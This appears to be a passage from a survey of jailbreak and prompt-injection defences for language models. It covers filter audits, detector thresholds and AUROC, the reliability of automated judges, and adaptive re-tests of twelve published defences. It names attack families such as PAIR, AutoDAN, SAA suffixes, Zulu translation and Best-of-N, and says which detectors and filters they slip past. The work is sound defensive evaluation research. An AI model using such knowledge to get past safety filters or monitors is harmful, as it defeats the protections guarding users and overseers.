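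The tests of semantic smoothing on Vicuna-13B first used prompts that had worked on 50 harmful requests without a defence. With smoothing in place, PAIR's prompts succeeded on 20% of the requests and AutoDAN's on 26%. When the attacks searched for new prompts against the defended model, PAIR succeeded on 34% and AutoDAN on 42%, compared with 76% and 90% against the undefended model.

Rewording a prompt seems able to stop some semantic attacks. A summary can leave out a fictional setting and keep the harmful request, which the model may then refuse. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, summarising alone cut the success rate of PAIR's prompts from 100% to 28%, while correcting the spelling only cut it to 52%. Pratap and colleagues argue that rewording cannot stop a semantic attack because a faithful rewording preserves the attack's meaning, but this seems too strong. Rewriting a prompt in the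 past tense is riskier, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results suggest that it could help an attacker.

Self-denoised smoothing masks random words, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote on the answers to the restored prompts. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. They prove a guarantee for classifying the sentiment or topic of a text after an attacker has replaced some words, but report only experiments for jailbreaks. With 30% of the words masked, Vicuna-13B refused every GCG prompt in the test and 86% of PAIR prompts made for the undefended model. It refused 68% when PAIR attacked the defended model directly.

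Pratap and colleagues expected this method to fail on role-play prompts because the 70% of words that remain visible largely determine the hidden ones. A model that fills in the gaps fluently would restore the attack.

### Rates with and without a filter

Without a defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 (the "other four" in the table) refused all 100 prompts. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, so the average attack success rate across the six models was 13.33%. The table compares these results with those of the five defences in the single-turn test.

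| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% | 13.33% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% | 11.53% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 4% | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 11% | 13.16% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 0% | 10.66% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 16.00% |

No defence protected both vulnerable models nearly as well as the original papers reported. If semantic smoothing had worked as well on Granite as it did against PAIR's prompts on Vicuna, the attack success rate would have fallen to about 11%, but it was 62.5%. The audit is large enough to rule out an effect of that size, at least for these prompts and models.

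Two of the predictions were specific, and the results matched them. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 successful jailbreaks. Erase-and-Check had a success rate of 13.16% whether Pratap and colleagues erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The prediction for self-denoised smoothing, that outcomes would follow the model's own behaviour with some added noise, was much easier to satisfy because almost any result is compatible with it.

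Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single-turn attacks, the choice of model matters more than the choice of filter. The table supports this, since each of the four resistant models did better without a filter than Phi-4 or Granite did with any of the five. But this was a static test on public prompts, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence about unpublished jailbreaks.

### How much of the variation is noise

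The averages depend almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite, because the other four models already refused everything without a defence and could only stay the same or get worse. Pratap and colleagues point out that adding a defence raised the attack success rate in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Seven of those 11 involve the four models that started at zero. For Phi-4 and Granite, the rate fell in six combinations and rose in four.

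The perplexity results give a rough idea of how much the rates vary between runs. A filter that never fires cannot change an outcome, yet the average fell from 13.33% to 11.53% and Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%. Pratap and colleagues also report that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered 803 records without any perplexity detection. If it blocked those prompts, which is unclear, some of the drop could be real. But blocking prompts cannot create new jailbreaks, so the rise in Gemma's rate from 0% to 5% must come from variation in the answers, the labels or the test setup.

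The filter may also differ from the published one. The audit describes it as a token-ratio detector with thresholds between 2 and 10, whereas Alon and Kamfonas found that the best simple threshold was a perplexity of about 1,000. Their classifier missed every human-written jailbreak in its test set, so a faithful copy would probably have done little better.

Erase-and-Check shows a larger unexplained change. As published, it only blocks prompts, but the attack success rate on DeepSeek rose from 0% without it to 11% with it. If both runs of 100 prompts had the same underlying success rate, the chance of all 11 successes falling in one run would be less than 1 in 1,000. Random variation in the model's answers is therefore an unlikely explanation. The two runs may have differed in some setting or in how the software passed prompts to the model.

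Another Erase-and-Check result is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. In 283 of its 1,800 records, every erased version of the prompt counted as unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues list 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version, so if "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the defence should have stopped all 283. Counting those 91 jailbreaks as blocked would lower the attack success rate from 13.16% to about 8%.

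These problems weaken the audit's most striking claim, that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the misspellings SmoothLLM introduces disrupt wording the model has learned to refuse but leave the attack readable. This is plausible, and they report a p-value of about 0.03. But across 30 comparisons, one or two could reach that level by chance, and Phi-4's rate moved by 13 points with a perplexity filter that detected nothing. Robey and colleagues had also seen success rates rise with heavier changes to the prompt, and attributed this to judges that count a confused reply as a jailbreak.

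The best evidence for a real effect is that Granite's rate fell from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing, a drop that remains statistically significant after a strict correction for 30 comparisons. Pratap and colleagues attribute it to noise from a small vote, partly because Phi-4's rate rose by 12 points with the same defence. That rise was not significant, so self-denoised smoothing may have helped Granite. However, 43 of the 600 conversations with this defence ended in software errors, and the unexplained change in DeepSeek's rate is a reason not to rely on any single comparison.

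The averages are too close together to rank the defences. Every average in the table is within three points of the undefended one, and with 100 prompts per model, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Labelling errors could add to the uncertainty, since an automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers and people checked only a subset.

The success rates could also be higher if attackers adapted their prompts to a particular filter, which nobody did in these tests. For instance, an attacker who knew that a system used semantic smoothing could look for prompts that still work after the system summarizes them.

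### Filters that judge content

The audit leaves out filters that check the model's answers, so its results do not show that filtering in general fails against semantic attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues tested jailbreaks against complete systems that filter both inputs and outputs. Nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter. This standard is generous, because a company would have to run all the filters together to get the same coverage, and would then have to accept the false alarms of each one.

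Llama Guard 3 is a content filter, but using the audit's totals to test it as a filter on the model's answers would be circular, because nearly every jailbreak counted is an answer that Llama Guard labelled as harmful. It would have blocked almost all of those answers, and any harmful answer it missed would also be missing from the count.

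## How alarm thresholds and automated judges shape the numbers

A detector can catch nearly every attack and still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose a chat service receives a million prompts and one in a thousand is an attack. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 2% of the prompts it flags are attacks.

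This share is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the base rate, meaning the share of prompts that are attacks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The same detector has a precision of 95% if half the prompts are attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half its alarms to be genuine. Anthropic's recent classifiers, which refuse less than 0.1% of traffic, operate in this range, but researchers have often tested detectors at a false-positive rate of 5%.

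Test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic does. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, used four test sets in which 52% to 63% of the examples were harmful. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations from a neighbouring field, the detection of AI agents that have followed instructions hidden in an email, a web page or another tool's output. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

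### What AUROC averages over

Researchers often avoid choosing an alarm threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows the detection rate at every possible false-positive rate $f$, so the area is

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{detection rate}(f)\; df$$

*When Benchmarks Lie* reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

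The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing how well detectors rank prompts. But it gives every false-positive rate the same weight, including rates that no company would accept. False-positive rates from 0% to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Suppose 8% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and the other 92% score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, yet the detector catches no attacks at any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 8%.

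A detector that catches attacks can have a respectable AUROC but very low precision. One of Abbasi and colleagues' own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to classify moved its precision from 3.9% to 11.7%.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

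Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, an audit from November 2026, measured how such detectors behave at fixed false-positive rates. They used four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The four detectors all read the model's internal signals:

- MTK compares the prompt's representation at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious.
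- A linear probe, the type of detector in Anthropic's final system, learns from the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related patterns in the hidden states.

To set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, a developer scores a set of harmless prompts and picks the value that only 5% of them exceed. The same threshold can give quite a different rate on other kinds of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to 500 harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. The table gives the false-positive rates.

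| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With only 200 prompts for setting the threshold, rates of up to about 9% could arise by chance. This could explain most of HiddenDetect's excess, but not MTK's 11.6% to 27.2%. MTK and the linear probe also had an unfair advantage on Dolly because their harmless reference prompts include some from that collection. This gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for other prompts. The overlap with Dolly cannot be the whole explanation, since GradSafe does not use Dolly prompts as references and still flagged 30.4% of real users' prompts on Mistral.

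MTK's average detection rate of 96.5% on Llama-2 depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate fell to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

Stricter thresholds can also flag a larger share of harmless examples in testing than in validation. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) chose thresholds for their detector that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless examples in the validation data, but one version flagged 0.5% of harmless text prompts in the test. This was at most about five false alarms, since the whole test set had only about 1,000 harmless inputs, but a fivefold increase would matter a great deal to a service with millions of users.

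### Attacks that score just below the threshold

The average detection rates hide large differences between attack families. The table gives MTK's AUROC and its detection rate with the ToxicChat thresholds, which were set with a target of 5% false positives. SAA puts the request into a fixed template and adds an optimised suffix. The Zulu attacks are requests translated into Zulu.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
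|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama-2, MTK has a slightly higher AUROC for SAA than for PAIR, but it catches only 11.4% of SAA prompts, compared with 76.8% of PAIR prompts. The SAA prompts get very similar scores, just below the threshold. A lower threshold, with a false-positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4%, would catch all of them. On Llama-3, where the AUROC is 0.918, MTK catches one SAA prompt in 500.

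All 500 of those SAA prompts make the same harmful request with different suffixes, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built a set of 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix evidently hides the attack from MTK, although it makes the text look stranger. A simple perplexity filter, which the audit included for comparison, flagged every prompt in the original SAA set on three of the four models. The filter caught few attacks from the more fluent families, so it could complement MTK but not replace it.

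A 1% false-positive rate is closer to what a public service could accept. The table gives each detector's range across the four models, averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912 to 0.962 | 55.4% to 74.2% | 12.5% to 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.881 to 0.950 | 40.3% to 70.5% | 18.8% to 41.6% |
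| GradSafe | 0.786 to 0.947 | 35.0% to 69.7% | 17.8% to 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 to 0.930 | 8.5% to 52.9% | 0.8% to 26.8% |

The table does not rank the detectors fairly, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all of them. But no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at the stricter setting. Among a million prompts with 1,000 attacks spread evenly over the twelve families, a detector with that average would catch 416 attacks and raise 9,990 false alarms.

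Results at a 1% false-positive rate are less precise than those at 5%, because a 1% threshold set on about 1,000 harmless prompts depends on only the ten highest scores. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

The audit was a static test with published prompts, so its low detection rates are more informative than its high ones.

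### Changing the reference examples

MTK's dependence on its reference prompts made it possible to test what happens when a developer adds examples of an attack that the detector misses. At each layer, MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and finds the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of malicious reference prompts closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. With $k = 3$, the average rank is 2 if the three nearest harmless prompts are closer than any malicious one, and 4 if two malicious prompts are closer than all three. A separate algorithm flags a prompt if its ranks across the layers are unusual for a harmless prompt. On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did.

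Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-like prompts that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they reset the threshold to give 5% false positives, and they averaged the results over three sets of reference prompts.

| Model | SAA, original | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA-like examples | Other families, original | Other families, control | Other families, with SAA-like examples |
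|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new SAA-like examples made MTK catch every SAA prompt, but its average detection rate for the other eleven families fell by six or seven percentage points. The control had almost no effect on these two models, so the SAA-like examples caused both changes. On Llama-2, the average detection rate for the other families fell no more than it did in the control.

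Mistral got worse on both measures. Most of the drop in SAA detection also occurred in the control, so the SAA-like examples may have contributed little to it. They clearly caused the drop in detection of the other attack families, from 41.7% in the control to 9.5%. A developer who tested only the attack the new examples targeted would have missed this second drop.

The choice of reference prompts can affect a detector's results even when nobody intends it to. MTK's random seed helps determine which prompts go into the reference set. Across 50 seeds, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%, so results from a single seed can be far from typical. The seeds in MTK's released software had the best average AUROC on three of the models and the second-best on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about how the developers chose them.

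### How well automated judges agree with people

Attack success rates depend on how accurately the judge labels the model's answers. A judge's precision is the share of answers it marks as successful that people also consider successful. Its recall is the share of successful answers that it marks as successful.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation data. One was the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that HarmBench's developers fine-tuned for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt. The last column gives the success rate each judge would report for the same answers, calculated from Gao's figures.

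| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The true rate was 45% according to the human labels. A paper that used the smallest Qwen model as its judge could report a nearly perfect defence on answers that the HarmBench classifier would count as a serious failure. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, so a better prompt might improve the recall of the general-purpose models.

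Two later studies compared judges on a set of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, which is harder because it leaves out the obvious refusals that nearly any judge can recognise. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the set and labelled an answer successful only if it showed an understanding of the harmful question and answered it completely, as 73 did. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reused the set but ran the prompted judges on a newer model. The first three rows below come from *JailMeter*, and the last two are calculated from Mu's figures for accuracy and other measures.

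| Judge | Underlying model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 53% | 85% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | 69% | 26% |
| JailMeter | GPT-4o mini | 93% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT | Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 81% | 89% |
| JADES | Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 87% | 92% |

StrongREJECT first checks whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. Huang and colleagues blame its low recall on grading criteria that are too abstract. But in Mu's test, the same kind of judge, running on a different underlying model, found 89% of the successful answers, so the model probably matters at least as much as the criteria. A paper that names "StrongREJECT" as its judge but not the underlying model therefore leaves out information readers need to interpret the results.

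The newer judges break the task into parts. JailMeter extracts the passages that bear on the harmful question and judges those, so that padding from the jailbreak does not affect the verdict. JADES splits the question into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each. JailMeter's developers also built the test set, which may have favoured their judge, but in Mu's comparison JADES and StrongREJECT both did better than JailMeter on that set. JADES also came first on 400 other answers, although its own developers had built that set.

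A useless judge can have high overall accuracy, much as a useless detector can have a high AUROC. In the July study, a method based on Llama Guard marked none of the 330 answers as successful and still agreed with 78% of the labels, because 78% of the answers were unsuccessful. If Llama Guard 3 misses successful answers in the same way, the attack success rates in Pratap and colleagues' audit are too low.

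### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

A researcher who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $s$ the judge's recall, and $c$ its specificity, which is the share of unsuccessful answers that it correctly rejects. The observed rate $p$ combines the successes that the judge finds with the failures that it mistakes for successes:

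$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In the July study, the HarmBench classifier found 62 of the 73 successful answers, so $s$ is 0.849. It correctly rejected 203 of the 257 unsuccessful ones, so $c$ is 0.790. Suppose a new test with this judge reports a success rate of 30%. The corrected rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.30 + 0.790 - 1}{0.849 + 0.790 - 1} = \frac{0.090}{0.639} \approx 14\%$$

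About 12 of the 30 percentage points would come from real successes and 18 from false positives.

The estimate is also less certain than the raw rate, because the recall and specificity are estimates too. With 100 answers in the new test, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval would run from 0% to about 31%. More test answers would narrow the interval, but some uncertainty would remain unless people also labelled more answers to measure the judge's errors. When successes are rare, most of that extra labelling should go to unsuccessful answers, because false positives then affect the estimate most.

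With these values, the HarmBench classifier overstates true attack success rates below about 58% and understates higher ones, so it would make a strong defence look weaker than it is. A judge with very low recall usually makes such a defence look stronger than it is.

Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. With the 83.5% precision from Gao's sample, the 30% would become 25%. This is a poor substitute when the new test has a different share of successful answers, because a judge's precision depends on the base rate, just as a detector's does. In Gao's sample, 45% of the answers were successful. With the same error rates but only 22% successful answers, as in the July study, the classifier's precision would fall from 83.5% to about 63%. The rest of the drop to 53% comes from higher error rates on the harder answers. Multiplying by precision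 also doesn't account for successes the judge misses.

### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues' correction still works if successful answers are more or less common in the new test than in the labelled sample, but not if the judge's error rates change. If the reported rate in the new test were 15% instead of 30%, the formula would give a true rate of about −9%, which is impossible. The most likely explanation is that the specificity, measured on a set without refusals, is too low for an ordinary test, which includes many plain refusals that the classifier rarely mistakes for successes.

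The judge's error rates are especially likely to change when researchers compare a model before and after adversarial training, because the two versions can write very different answers and the judge may be better at grading one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem for ordinary test questions. The denominator of the formula, $J = s + c - 1$, measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones. For one judge of biology answers, $J$ was 0.09 with one model and 0.38 with the other. Applying the same error rates to both models in a biology comparison produced a corrected estimate that confidently favoured the less accurate model. In simulations with a large enough gap in $J$, the correction made the comparison worse than using the judge's uncorrected results.

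A judge can also be too inaccurate for its errors to be corrected, because the correction divides by $J$, and a small $J$ magnifies every error in the other numbers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with 6,642 human labels, and some of its tests had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. In such a test, $J$ is twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, which makes $J$ negative, and at most 58% for Gemma 27B, which makes $J$ at most 0.16.

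Those figures are lower than a typical test would give because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. But a researcher checking whether a reported success is real has to judge the same kind of answer.

Even with a perfect judge, zero successes in 40 requests, as in the MixAT tests, still allow a true rate of up to about 7%. If the judge finds only 26% of successes, as StrongREJECT did in the July study, the true rate could be as high as 28%. Even this limit requires a reliable estimate of the judge's recall, the share of successes it finds. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a low-recall judge that checked transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also labelled some of the cases.

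Repeated attempts create the opposite error, because a request often counts as broken after a single false positive. If the judge wrongly marks one unsuccessful answer in a thousand, an attack with 1,000 tries per request would appear to break 63% of requests even if it never succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect with Best-of-N, run with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The study recommends collecting several answers that the judge marks as successful for each request, instead of stopping at the first.

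Hu and colleagues found that Best-of-N never succeeded against CAT, so false positives cannot have inflated that success rate. False positives could account for part of Best-of-N's near-perfect success rate against the undefended model, which probably produces many more answers that engage with the request without really fulfilling it.

### A stricter standard of harm

Even a perfectly corrected rate only estimates what the human labellers would have decided. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the outcome researchers want to measure from the judge used as a proxy for it, and point out that many jailbreak studies never define that outcome precisely. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked, whereas Huang and colleagues required a complete answer to the original question.

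Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 answers that the HarmBench classifier had marked as successful, using a stricter standard. Only three (7.5%) contained harm that someone could act on. If the same share held elsewhere, a reported success rate of 40% would fall to 3% by this standard. With only 40 answers, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

The right standard depends on the purpose of the test. Someone estimating the immediate danger from a model needs to know whether its answers would help an attacker. For a developer testing refusal training, a compliant answer with incorrect chemistry is still a failure, because a more capable model with the same training might get the chemistry right.

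## Twelve published defences re-tested by adaptive attackers

Even a perfect judge can only grade answers to the attacks that testers send. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and none proved robust.

### The argument for adaptive testing

The case for testing this way has three premises:

1. An attacker can send queries to a deployed defence, see what gets through, and often find out how the defence works.
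2. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defence is only as secure as the best available attack allows.
3. A fixed test set is a sample of past attacks, most of which people found by attacking other systems.

A defence can therefore pass a fixed test and still fail against the best available attack, so passing does not establish robustness.

The first premise holds for any public chatbot, although companies keep many details of their safeguards secret. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Secrecy helped only a little in the re-test. One defence, MELON, relies on a check that attackers supposedly do not know about. With Llama-3.3-70B as the protected model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% with full knowledge.

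The second premise fits some kinds of harm better than others. A single working jailbreak could be enough to help someone build a weapon. But a company trying to reduce spam cares more about the typical attempt, so a filter that stops most attempts is useful even if an expert can beat it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

Their data support the third premise. The standard attack in one of their benchmarks is a fixed template, which never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even when the model had no defence. An automated search for new attacks succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. A worthless defence added to GPT-5 Mini could therefore have scored perfectly against the fixed template.

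### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers learned this lesson earlier with image classifiers. The usual attack follows the classifier's gradients to find small changes to a picture that cause a wrong label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference whose designers claimed they could withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker who follows them, but the harmful changes still existed and attacks that worked around the gradients could still find them.

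According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a defence is probably obfuscating its gradients if attacks without access to the network succeed while attacks with full access fail, because extra information should never leave an attacker worse off.

Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks before publishing them, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences tested this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that each defence requires a tailored adaptive attack.

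Adversarial training held up better when it repeated the attack search at every step, as in the method Madry and colleagues published in 2018. An attacker can run a new search on a model trained on fixed examples. Repeating the search during training penalises the classifier for the worst change the search can currently find, so the weights keep changing until a search of that strength finds little. If the search is weak, training can lower the loss by making the search fail, which brings back obfuscated gradients.

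### Jailbreak defences and prompt-injection defences

Only two of the twelve defences in the 2025 re-test faced jailbreaks. The other ten faced prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in an email or similar material to make the model act against its user. The two problems are related, but a result for one may not apply to the other.

RPO, one of the two jailbreak defences, adds protective text to the prompt. Its developers optimised this text against known attacks. Two kinds of automated attack succeeded against RPO on 96% and 98% of HarmBench requests.

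The other, Circuit Breakers, retrains a model so that its internal states during a harmful answer move away from their original values, while its states for harmless text stay nearly the same. When the model starts to write something harmful, its answer should break down before it becomes useful. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. GCG and PAIR had rarely succeeded against a Circuit Breakers model in the tests by Hu and colleagues, so testing with either attack alone would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

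The re-test did not include R2D2, CAT or MixAT, so it provides no direct evidence about them. The closest comparison is Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector whose developers trained it with a minimax objective, as in adversarial training. They had reported that it missed almost no attacks, even in some adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case and got the protected model to perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. Training against an attacker evidently helps little if real attackers can search more widely than the one used in training.

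Two other defences, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model itself to ignore injected instructions. StruQ failed in every case. Against MetaSecAlign, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%.

The table covers the remaining seven defences, all of them add-ons. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasise the user's request, and the next four are detectors. MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates on 80 test cases, and the last gives the share of ordinary tasks the system completed.

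| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
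| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard, a trained detector, resisted attacks best on Gemini, though 71% still succeeded. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, and it might stop fewer attacks at a detection threshold that a company could accept.

On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting had the lowest attack success rate, 47%, compared with 75% for the undefended model. This suggests that Spotlighting added some robustness, at least against this search, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add none. They expect that a larger budget would produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible because their search varied a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

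The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many participants worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

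### Effort, account bans and comparability

Nasr and colleagues respond to the objection that real attackers have limited resources by saying they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how many resources it takes to break. They accept that a defence can rely on an attack needing too much computation, as encryption does, but only if the amount needed is far beyond what current technology can deliver.

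Their results also depended less on unlimited effort than this exchange suggests. The search sent at most 800 queries per case and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. Those medians exclude failed searches, but an ordinary user could easily send that many queries.

Account bans are a more serious objection, because they could stop an attacker long before the 800th query. In one competition challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. An attacker would therefore need about 250 attempts on average instead of nine, and a company that closed accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests could stop many people. But with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, perhaps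 because participants put different amounts of effort into the two challenges.

OpenAI relies on this kind of deterrence in its GPT-5.6 system card. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. Like Sharma and colleagues, it assumes that making a biological weapon requires help with many steps, so frequent refusals or bans would hinder an attacker. For cyberattacks, which can take hundreds of turns, OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if every turn needs its own jailbreak.

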